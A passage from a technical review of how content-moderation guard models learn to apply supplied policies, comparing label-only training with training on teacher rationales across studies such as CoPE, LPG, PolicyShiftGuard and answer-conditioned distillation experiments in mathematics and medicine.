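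The main test by Li and colleagues shuffles the rules and sometimes deletes the one that an item breaks, which changes the correct verdict to "safe". LPG was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a version without internal steps and about 73% for one that wrote its reasoning out. The four-point gain over the version without internal steps is larger than any gain DT-Guard got from rationales. Li and colleagues describe that version as a direct-verdict guard trained on the same data. But if its training kept their loss on the teacher's written reasoning, it also learned from rationales, and the four points measure only the effect of the internal steps.

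They also deleted only the rule that had been violated and counted how often existing models changed an "unsafe" verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model, which its developers had trained to apply rules supplied at run time, did so in only 36%.

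## CoPE: teaching a model to read different policies

LPG learned to apply supplied rules with the help of a teacher's rationales. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter moderation model from December 2025, also receives a policy with every item, but it learned from labels alone. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it as an adapter on Google's Gemma 2. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the model outputs a single token, 0 or 1. The team lists written explanations as future work.

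The labels came from SafetyKit, a moderation tool in which GPT-4 reasons about each item in several passes and gives a rationale for every label. The team read these rationales when it revised its policies, so they may have improved the training data even though CoPE was trained on the labels alone.

### One text under opposed policies

The team calls its method Contradictory Example Training. The team wrote policies for seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area, it wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict, each worded differently. It made policies more permissive by removing bans or adding exceptions, and stricter by doing the reverse.

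In some areas, it then made three to five versions of each of the five policies, each with a smaller edit, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, and the rest of the wording unchanged. That produced about 15 to 25 policies per area. The same texts received new labels under each policy, so many appear in the training set with both labels.

A student can't learn such a set by ignoring the policy. Suppose a text is "safe" under one policy and "unsafe" under another. A student that looks only at the text gives the same probability $s$ of "unsafe" both times, so its loss on the two examples is

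$$-\log(1-s) - \log s \;\geq\; 2\log 2,$$

with the minimum at $s = 1/2$. It can't reduce the loss any further without using the policy, and whichever verdict it settles on is right exactly once. If a share $q$ of the training set consists of such pairs, a student that ignores the policy can be right on at most $1 - q/2$ of the examples.

Deleting the exception for quotations changes the label on the passenger's post about the insult on the bus from "safe" to "unsafe". A student that flags every quoted insult fails under the original policy, and one that allows every calm post fails under the edited policy. The post is equally calm both times, so the two labels are enough, without a written explanation, to rule out calmness as the reason the label changed.

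Other developers use similar data. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs the same content with questions about two neighbouring categories of harm, one answered "yes" and the other "no", in a training set of about 4.4 million examples. *SingGuard* (2026) edits the scope or exemptions of a rule and relabels the same content under the edited version.

### Strict and lenient policies

A student could still get both versions of the bus post right without reading the exception, by learning only that policies with fewer exceptions flag more posts. With CoPE's five levels of strictness, it could estimate how strict the policy is and how offensive the text is, then compare the two. If each stricter policy bans everything that the milder ones ban, this shortcut always works.

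In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a shortcut in tests on regulatory rules. They trained probes on models' internal activity, using scenarios that each appeared under one permissive rule and one prohibitive rule. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached an AUC of 0.943. When they crossed two rules with two scenarios so that neither alone predicted the label, the same kind of probe reached only 0.616, not far above guessing. The crossed cases also require comparing numbers, which may explain part of the drop.

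A crossed version of the bus example needs two policies that are equally strict:

| Policy | Passenger reports the insult | Character in a story says it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts reports but not fiction | Safe | Unsafe |
| Exempts fiction but not reports | Unsafe | Safe |

CoPE's smaller edits can create cases like these. One edited policy might protect immigrants but not disabled people, while another does the opposite, and the training set might contain insults against both groups. But the team made these edits in only some areas and doesn't report how many labels the edits changed.

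### Which clause decided the case

Labels under opposed policies show that the policy matters, but not which clause determines the label. A student could label the bus post correctly under both policies by allowing anything in quotation marks whenever the policy has an exception for quotations. Another labelled post could correct this mistake, but a rationale explaining the purpose of the exception might correct it using only the original post, provided the teacher understood the exception.

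Developers can also use labels to identify the deciding clause by deleting one clause at a time. If the bus post becomes "unsafe" only when the quotation exception is missing, that exception must have decided the case. This doesn't work when two clauses lead to the same result. If the policy also exempts people who describe abuse they have witnessed, the label changes only when both exceptions are deleted.

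Another reason the quotation exception may be harder for CoPE than its training policies is that allowing someone to quote an insult "in order to report or condemn it" depends on the author's purpose. The team avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. To fit the team's format, the exception would have to describe something visible in the text, such as an insult that the author attributes to someone else and doesn't endorse.

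### Binocular Labeling

All of this assumes that the labels follow the policies. To check that without reading every text, the team used a procedure called Binocular Labeling. A person wrote a policy, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reworded it as much as possible without changing its meaning. SafetyKit then labelled the same texts under both wordings.

The team accepted the labels where they matched, and people decided which label was more faithful to the original policy where they differed. The team used these disagreements and SafetyKit's explanations to clarify the policy, then repeated the process until the labels from the two wordings agreed with an F1 above 0.9. People corrected the remaining disagreements.

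This is an efficient way to find unclear wording, but it misses any mistake that GPT-4 makes under both wordings. If GPT-4 treats every comparison of people to vermin as an attack, it will flag the bus post twice. The labels will match, so nobody will review them, and CoPE will train on the mistake.

The procedure measures agreement between two sets of machine labels, but Chakrabarti and Willner also describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement among humans. The paper gives no figures for human agreement.

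### CoPE's scores

The team tested CoPE on texts and policy variations held out of training. The table gives F1 in percent. Ethos is an outside dataset of hate speech, and the other tests are the team's own.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Ethos | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
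| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test, and it answers in less than 0.2 seconds on one A100 processor. The paper claims results in seven areas but has no table for violent threats or drug sales. The team tested only English.

On the team's own tests, CoPE had an advantage besides its ability to interpret policies. It was trained on labels from the team and SafetyKit, so it could learn how they apply a policy, while GPT-4o received only the policy's text. On harassment, GPT-4o had no false positives but caught only 17% of violations, which suggests that it applied the policies more narrowly than the team did. On Ethos, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o and beat Llama Guard 3 by one point, even though Llama Guard 3 uses fixed categories of harm.

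The unseen policies were also variations on familiar ones, and some may have differed from a training policy by only one clause. An area of harm absent from training would have been a harder test.

The CoPE team did no ablations. It didn't train a student on the same texts under a single policy per area, so we can't tell how much the contradictory examples contributed. It also didn't train a version with rationales. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that released CoPE, so they have a commercial interest in its success. SafetyKit and OpenAI gave the project in-kind support. These ties make an outside replication more valuable than usual, though they are no reason to dismiss the scores.

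The most useful missing figure is how often CoPE changes its verdict when a policy change requires it. Average scores can hide failures to do so. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 50,000 social media notes in which a policy change alters the labels of 10,000. A classifier that applied the old policy perfectly and ignored the change would still label 80% of the notes correctly.

### Opposed policies with and without rationales

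The closest study to the missing comparison is *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), in which Song, Xu and colleagues trained student models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge images under supplied policies. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or comes from a news report, and a program applied the policy to those facts to produce the labels. The program applies the rules consistently, though the labels can still contain mistakes about an image.

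To measure policy fidelity, the researchers paired a policy that an image breaks with one that the same image complies with, and counted the pair as correct only if the model judged both correctly. They averaged the results so that images with many pairs didn't dominate the average. A model that ignores the policy scores zero. The 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner for images had an average F1 of 57.9 but got only 10.5% of pairs right.

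The students trained on the same 3,000 examples, either with labels alone or with a rationale before each label. The rationales were answer-conditioned, with one sentence each about the image, the policy and the decision.

| Student | Policies | F1, labels only | F1, with rationales | Pairs right, labels only | Pairs right, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Familiar | 85.2 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 51.0 |
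| 3B | New | 46.4 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 41.9 |
| 7B | Familiar | 87.8 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 60.3 |
| 7B | New | 57.9 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 41.4 |

The label-only students followed policy changes better in every row, by 10 to 25 points. The hopeful hypothesis predicts the opposite. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model got 9.5% of pairs right on the familiar policies and none on the new ones, so labels can teach a model a great deal about using a policy.

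The result doesn't isolate the effect of training on rationales, because the rationale-trained students also wrote their reasoning before each verdict, and Song and colleagues didn't test them without that step. The rationales may also have outweighed the short labels in the loss, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

In a second stage, Song and colleagues trained the label-only students on more opposed pairs, with an extra loss that compares the two sides:

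$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{pass}}]\big).$$

Here $s_{\text{block}}$ is the student's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, and $s_{\text{pass}}$ is its score under the policy that allows it. The loss is zero once the gap between them reaches the margin $m$. For the larger student, this stage raised the share of correct pairs on new policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on familiar policies from 83.1% to 73.8%.

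Without the pair loss, the extra training lowered the larger student's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2, so putting opposed labels in the data doesn't guarantee an improvement. Chakrabarti and Willner don't mention such a loss for CoPE.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes another image guard, which writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label under the supplied policy. Its developers worked with five policies. The guard got 4.0% of pairs right on Song and colleagues' test.

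### Changing one rule

Sadhu and colleagues tested text models in a similar way. In one of their cases, a rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A bank that makes simplified checks on a dormant retail account holding $2,500 breaks the rule, but it complies if the account is institutional. Swapping the two limits reverses both verdicts. A detector gets credit only if all four verdicts are right, which random guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time.

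An 8-billion-parameter Llama that had to answer in one token got none of the 200 sets right. When it reasoned step by step, it got 74.4% right on a sample of 40 sets. This is strong evidence that writing out its reasoning can help a model apply a rule, at least when the rule involves finding a number and comparing it with another. But this was the same model with a different prompt, so the result isn't evidence about training on rationales.

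LPG got 1.0% of the sets right, despite its internal steps and its training on rationales. Sadhu and colleagues also edited the violated rule in cases that LPG had correctly flagged. LPG changed its verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of cases when they deleted the rule, but in only 7.1% when they replaced it with the version that permits the same conduct.

Yet LPG correctly named the position of the violated rule 91% to 95% of the time. The other rules in the list came from unrelated areas of regulation, so it could find the right one by topic alone. An auditor who saw the correct rule cited would probably assume LPG had applied it. The test had no label-only version of LPG, so we can't attribute its failure to the rationales. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test CoPE, which also has to answer in one token and could have the same difficulty.

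### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that read a policy and reason about it before labelling a text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which a model has to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, the smaller for 43.6%, and the general-purpose models they were built from for about 32%. The CoPE paper mentions gpt-oss-safeguard but doesn't compare CoPE with it.

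OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the policy. This supports training a dedicated classifier for a policy that rarely changes, and it suggests that such a classifier does not need to reason at run time.

One likely reason is that labels show how people apply a policy in cases that its text leaves unclear. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a test based on the social network Bluesky, models given earlier moderation decisions, without being trained on them, did about as well as models given the written policy, with an F1 of about 0.6.

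But OpenAI's observation is almost no evidence about whether rationales help in training. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labels for the task, while gpt-oss-safeguard had only the policy, so they differed in the amount of task-specific data as well as in how they answered. The observation also doesn't apply to a policy that changed yesterday, because nobody has tens of thousands of labels for it yet.

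Reasoning from the policy at run time has its own problems. OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation breaks. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. With these linked rules, its score rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy. It therefore seems to struggle mainly with finding and combining the relevant clauses in a long policy.

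More reasoning helped most with the complicated policies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used its highest reasoning setting instead of a low one, a more lenient version of the score rose by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions but changed little on independent rules. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that decides when to reason, also found that reasoning corrected more verdicts than it made wrong at almost every point in training.

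Even so, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a statement that it had attributed to someone else or denied. A guard that makes this mistake will flag the passenger's report of the insult, even if the policy clearly exempts it.

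## What students take from faulty explanations

How much harm bad explanations do in moderation depends partly on how often teachers write them, and few developers have checked.

Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of the rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for NVIDIA's guard model. The common problems were repetition, excessive length and mentions of the correct labels, which they had shown R1. They wrote rules to detect phrases typical of overthinking or of a leaked label, checked for repeated word sequences, and had a language model judge the rationales. They then regenerated faulty rationales and did more rounds of reading and filtering.

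The rules mostly catch faults of style. A rationale that calls the bus post safe because it is calm would pass them if it were brief, didn't repeat itself and didn't mention a supplied label. The language model might reject it, but only if it were instructed to compare the reasons with the policy. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly analyse whether the rationales were correct.

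A sample of 100 is also too small to find mistakes about rare exceptions. If one item in 500 quotes abuse in order to report it, about four in five random samples of 100 will contain no such item.

R1 also had very little policy to follow. For WildGuardMix, its prompt lists 13 categories of harm, such as "Cyberattacks", without definitions or exceptions. The prompt gives the labels, followed by an instruction to "determine why the prompt and response fall into the harmful categories", and the printed template has the same wording for harmless items. A reviewer could check whether R1 had picked a suitable category, but not whether it had applied a detailed rule correctly, because the prompt contains no such rule.

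Pinterest uses a stricter check. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that screens images and text for one kind of low-quality content. A teacher model explains each human label, and a second model reviews the explanation alongside the image and the label. The faults it checks for include "forced rationalization", which would fit the rationale that linked fare dodging to violence in ThinkGuard's training data, and "spurious feature focus", which would fit the one about the bus post's calm tone. Depending on the fault, the system keeps the rationale, sends it back to the teacher for repair, or drops it.

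Gao and colleagues claim no production gains from this review. Their teacher must also avoid revealing Pinterest's internal guidance, so its rationales can't quote the clause that decides a case. A student can learn from these rationales which features of an image matter, but not how the rule is worded.

### Correct labels with faulty reasons

The best measurements of faulty reasoning in moderation come from *VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which had models write rationales that a program can check. Each rationale must mark whom a comment is about, whether that is a person or a group, and whether the comment refers to them openly. It must also mark the label, the category of abuse and the author's stance, which can be attacking someone, opposing an attack, quoting or reporting one, or mentioning the target neutrally. For the bus post, "quote or report" would be the reason for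 the label "safe".

The dataset has 8,000 Chinese social media comments, including 1,440 harmless ones that look abusive. A language model drafted the rationales, and four graduate students corrected them. Yuan and colleagues trained three models on 5,600 of the comments and tested them on 1,600 others. The last two columns of the table give the share of correctly labelled comments on which the model got at least one other mark wrong.

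| Model | Label F1, before | Label F1, after | Stance F1, before | Stance F1, after | Faulty record, before | Faulty record, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.4 | 96.7 | 54.4 | 78.4 | 62.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 95.3 | 30.6 | 80.9 | 61.6% | 41.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 77.6 | 96.1 | 42.5 | 75.4 | 88.4% | 38.1% |

Training on corrected rationales improved both the labels and the reasons, but about two in five correct labels still came with a mistake elsewhere in the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without training on the task, had an F1 of 97.6 on labels, but its records were faulty for 43.2% of the comments it labelled correctly.

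Some of these mistakes are minor. The models did worst at marking whether a comment refers openly to its target, which was also the part of the record that human annotators disagreed about most. The lower stance scores are more worrying because the annotators agreed well about stance. These scores suggest that the students sometimes chose the right label while misunderstanding what the commenter was doing. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a student on labels alone, so their results don't show whether the rationales improved the students' labels.

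Checks on labels can miss faulty reasons in training data too. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running personal conversations, is an example from outside moderation. Its developers had all 1,533 items graded by a model that played no part in building the data, then read a sample of the results by hand. Close to a fifth of the written reasons were wrong, compared with only seven of the accompanying reference replies.

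The most direct test would be to train students on the same labels with sound, shuffled or deliberately wrong rationales, but nobody seems to have done this in content moderation. BD-LLM's student lost about four points of AUC on two unfamiliar datasets after training on ChatGPT's ordinary rationales, but this result is only a rough substitute for that test.

Wadhwa and colleagues trained students on shuffled rationales for question answering. On commonsense questions, two students larger than GPT-2 scored 19.4% and 25.8% when the rationale came before the label, and 72.2% and 71.1% when it came after. If moderation works the same way, students that give the label first, such as ThinkGuard, should be much less vulnerable to incoherent rationales. But shuffling only removes the argument. A student could learn a persuasive wrong argument whether it comes before or after the label.

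### Mathematics with the answer in view

The strongest evidence that a rationale with the right answer can harm a student comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems both with and without seeing the answer. When it saw the answer, it had to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of the two sets.

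The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first two trained students are the main comparison, and the others saw the answer with different instructions.

| Training rationales | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 95.2 |
| Answer-blind | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, write reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

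Training on answer-conditioned rationales lowered the student's score by 16.2 points. The answer-blind student did no better than the original model, so the answer-conditioned rationales damaged a skill the model already had. The shorter length of the answer-conditioned solutions doesn't explain the drop, because a student trained on answer-blind solutions cut to the same length scored 95.0.

The gap between the two students was larger on harder problems. They did equally well on the easiest problems in MATH-500, but the answer-conditioned student was about 20 points behind the answer-blind student on the two hardest levels. On AIME, a harder competition, the answer-conditioned student scored 44.4 and the answer-blind student scored 71.7.

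Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the answer, since seeing the answer alone lowered performance by only about a point. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about 12 of the 16.2 points lost, which is closer to three quarters than to the two-thirds Lee and colleagues report.

The damaging solutions tended to give the answer early. When the model was shown the answer, it stated it in the first fifth of its reasoning 47% of the time, compared with 27% when it had to find the answer itself. Of the solutions written with the answer shown, 438 stated it early and 497 didn't. Lee and colleagues trained one student on each group. The first scored 64.2 and the second 86.2. When the model solved the same two groups of problems without seeing the answers, students trained on its solutions scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems wasn't the cause.

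Cutting only the line where the answer first appeared raised the answer-conditioned student's score from 64.2 to 88.8. Students seem to learn from such solutions to state an answer before working it out. The answer-conditioned student did this more often than the answer-blind student, and it failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when it learned from two teachers from other model families, and the loss was about 9 points on two programming tests. The loss is not limited to one model, but a developer can't assume that a different student will lose 16 points.

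### Medicine, with better answers and worse steps

Faulty training text made answers worse in mathematics, but *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* describes students whose answers improved while their written reasoning got worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning for questions from the US medical licensing exam, then tested it on 1,273 other questions. The student's accuracy, based on a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

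To check the reasoning, the researchers split each answer into steps and gave the steps one at a time to another language model, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question and the correct answer. It was instructed to ignore style and look only for factual errors. Excluding steps where its verdict was uncertain, it found errors in 30.6% of steps before training and 50.3% after.

The table's accuracy figures for the two smaller Qwen students come from majority votes, so accuracy is best compared within a row.

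| Student | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Faulty steps, before | Faulty steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 84.4 | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9 | 86.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Mistral, the weakest model, improved in both respects, probably because it had the most medical knowledge to gain. The other models learned to write like experts but lacked the knowledge to get the details right. Qwen3-8B did worst on steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, where its error rate nearly doubled from 31.1% to 61.8%.

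The exact percentages depend on the judge, but other judges and prompts also gave increases, ranging from 7.7 to 19.8 points. A clinician who didn't know which model had written each step found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the trained student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The clinician read only 150 steps, so on its own the difference between the two versions of the student could be chance, but it agrees with the larger audit.

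Kimi found errors in 17.3% of the teacher's steps, too few for copying alone to explain the student's mistakes. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, produced a student with fewer faulty steps (41.1%), though that student's accuracy also rose less. Removing every error from the teacher's rationales might therefore not stop a student from writing false ones.

The study has no student trained on labels alone, so the better answers may have come mainly from learning which option is correct, with the reasoning contributing little.

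### Why moderation may differ

No moderation comparison shows that giving the teacher the label causes a loss as large as the one in mathematics. ThinkGuard and NVIDIA's guard model were both trained on answer-conditioned rationales, and on average both did slightly better than their label-only controls. HARE comes closest to testing the two kinds of rationale against each other in moderation, and its answer-conditioned rationales did about as well as its answer-blind ones.

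One likely reason is that many moderation judgements don't require step-by-step reasoning. A student can recognise a death threat without it, and writing new rationales changed only 5.08% of verdicts in the LeanGuard test. Lee and colleagues also found no clear difference between their two students on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, which, like moderation, have a few fixed answers.

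But both students had trained on solutions to mathematics problems, so those multiple-choice results show only that bad mathematical reasoning didn't spread to other subjects. They leave open whether a student could safely learn from answer-conditioned explanations of multiple-choice questions, which would be the closer match to moderation.

Some policies also require several steps, as the exception for quotations does. A rationale that opens with "this post is harmful because" skips all of those steps. NVIDIA's prompt, which gives R1 the labels and asks why the text is harmful, is similar to the instruction that did the most damage in mathematics. A developer could easily count how many rationales state the verdict in their first fifth, as Lee and colleagues did.

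The medical result depends on how much the answer reveals about the reasoning behind it. The researchers found no increase in errors on a school science test, where the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers. The share of faulty steps went from 9.2% to 8.6%. A moderation label reveals as little about the reasons as a diagnosis does. But most claims in a moderation rationale are about the post itself, and a student model can check those without specialist knowledge, though it may need outside knowledge for slang and coded insults. NVIDIA's one-sentence rationales leave less room for false claims than its 15-sentence ones, although nobody has compared their accuracy.

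Moderation labels are often disputed, whereas the answer a teacher sees in mathematics is nearly always correct. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared two models' decisions under Bluesky's policy and found that when the models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these disagreements. Where one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the reviewers agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases, and on which model had cited the policy better in 60%.

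This makes faulty rationales harder to count, since a reviewer may reject a rationale only because they read the rule differently. It may also make answer-conditioned rationales more harmful than they are in mathematics. If an annotator has wrongly labelled the bus post "unsafe", a teacher given that label will probably write a rationale supporting it, while a teacher not given the label might classify the post correctly.

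### Students that explain better than before

The deterioration in medicine hasn't appeared in the moderation studies that measured explanations before and after training. After training, Yuan and colleagues' students made fewer mistakes in their records, and Piot and Parapar's annotators accepted more of the student's explanations. Both projects checked their training data more carefully than most. Yuan and colleagues corrected every rationale by hand, and Piot and Parapar discarded posts the teacher had mislabeled. The untrained models also didn't know the annotators' conventions, so some of the improvement may come from learning those.

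Fraud detection offers another contrary example. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations written by a larger teacher such as DeepSeek-R1. Their system, FraudCoT, judges an item from its text and its links to other items, such as other reviews by the same user. They report that the untrained teachers often wrote rationales that didn't match the correct label, while the trained students' explanations were "more calibrated and faithful".

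That observation is a single sentence, with no figures or description of how the explanations were judged. It may mean only that the students' conclusions matched the labels more often, which isn't evidence that the reasons caused the verdicts. Two of the three datasets are also about whether an Amazon review is helpful, a task that differs from detecting fraud and differs even more from applying a written policy. The result is compatible with the medical audit, because a student can agree with the labels more often while making more false claims in its explanations.

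### Keeping rationales with the correct verdict

The usual remedy for faulty rationales is to keep only those that reach the correct label, but some of those still contain bad reasoning. All the damaging solutions in Lee and colleagues' experiment had passed such a filter. In the medical audit, the error rate in the student's explanations rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions it answered correctly both before and after training.

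Training on filtered rationales can also make a student worse than it was before. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained students with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters on correctly answered mathematics problems. Most did worse on five mathematics tests than they had before training. Results were mostly positive on puzzles chosen because the students had a lot to learn from the teachers. The cause is unresolved, but the declines are a good reason to compare a trained student with the untrained model as well as with other trained students.

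A filter can also distort the training set if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found such a pattern in seven language models that labelled news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

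Suppose Haiku wrote rationales for these comments and a developer kept only those that matched the human labels. The filter would keep about 88% of the rationales for harmless comments without "you", but only 49% of those for harmless comments that use "you" four or more times. The student would then train on relatively few explanations of why directly addressing someone can be harmless. Zhang and colleagues' version of the filter would still keep the human labels for comments whose rationales were removed.

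The filter also relies on a correct answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited nine public tests of policy-based decisions and found answers that were marked wrong even though the supplied policy supported them. Filtering with such a key would remove sound rationales and keep rationales for wrong answers.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, add two more filters. After adjusting the share of rationales with correct answers, they remove near-duplicates and then keep the rationales that most help the student predict the answer. Their measure compares the student's perplexity, or uncertainty about the answer $a$ to a question $q$, with and without the rationale $r$:

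$$\text{difficulty}(r) = \frac{\text{PPL}(a \mid r, q)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid q)}.$$

A low value means the rationale makes the answer easier to predict. A student with 250 million parameters improved from 67.1% to 99.6% on a puzzle about tracking objects, but only from 12.3% to 13.7% on a set of arithmetic problems.

This measure could be risky for content moderation. A rationale that ends with "so the post is unsafe" makes the label very easy to predict, however poor its reasons are. The measure could therefore favour rationales that reveal the label, the kind that did the most harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A developer could remove explicit verdicts before calculating the measure, but a one-sided argument based on the wrong reason would still score well.

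### Withholding the label

Lee and colleagues recommend answer-blind rationales, which the teacher writes without seeing the correct answer. The teacher then fails on some items, probably the hardest ones, and the student gets no correct explanation for them. When Lee and colleagues showed the teacher the answer for only those items and added the resulting rationales, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 91.2 in a single run.

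In moderation, a developer can keep the human label for such an item and train on it without a rationale. If the student needs a rationale for every item, the results in mathematics suggest having the teacher apply the policy first and use the label only as a final check. A developer could easily test this on a guard model by changing the teacher's prompt while keeping the labels and the student the same.

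Withholding the label doesn't correct the teacher's own misreading of a policy. In DT-Guard, experts review items on which the teacher consistently contradicts the original label. This kind of review could reveal a mistake by either the teacher or the annotators, but not one they share.

### Learning from wrong rationales

Other methods train on wrong rationales instead of discarding them. *SCOTT* has the teacher write rationales for both correct and incorrect answers, then trains the student to give the answer each rationale supports, even when that answer is wrong. For a post that repeats an insult, a moderation student would answer "safe" after a rationale arguing that the post only quotes the insult, and "unsafe" after one arguing that repeating the insult spreads it. This should prevent the student from ignoring its rationale and relying on a shortcut from the post to the label.

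SCOTT's training makes the student's answer more consistent with its rationale, which could make the explanations more faithful, but it doesn't make the rationale true. If the method worked perfectly and the student wrongly wrote that the bus post endorses the insult, the student would have to answer "unsafe". Consistency could therefore reduce accuracy in a student whose immediate verdicts are more accurate than its rationales. The method also offers little to guard models that give the verdict before the rationale.

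*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) proposes teaching the student to correct errors. The teacher writes a correct and an incorrect rationale with similar reasoning but different conclusions, and the student learns to answer from the correct one and repair the incorrect one. For the bus post, the incorrect rationale could overlook that the author is reporting someone else's words. Such pairs would draw attention to the detail that decides the case, provided the teacher can identify it.

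FraudCoT instead makes wrong rationales less likely. If $c$ is 1 when a rationale reaches the correct label and 0 when it doesn't, the loss for a rationale $r$ written about an item $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,c \log P(r \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,(1-c)\log\big(1 - P(r \mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards the student for reproducing rationales with correct labels, and the second penalises it for reproducing those with incorrect labels. The penalty is weak when the student already assigns a rationale a low probability, so Li and colleagues had to give the penalty a large weight, and they got the best results at $\lambda = 100$. Removing the penalty lowered performance on all three datasets.

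The value of $c$ still depends only on the verdict, so the student learns to imitate a bad reason for a correct label and to avoid a mostly sound rationale that goes wrong in its last step. For the exception in the bus example, a more useful check would compare the author's stance, as described in the rationale, with a human annotation, as Yuan and colleagues' program can. It would reject a rationale that called the post safe but described the passenger as attacking the neighbour. People would have to annotate the stance as well as the label, and a policy with other exceptions would need other annotations.
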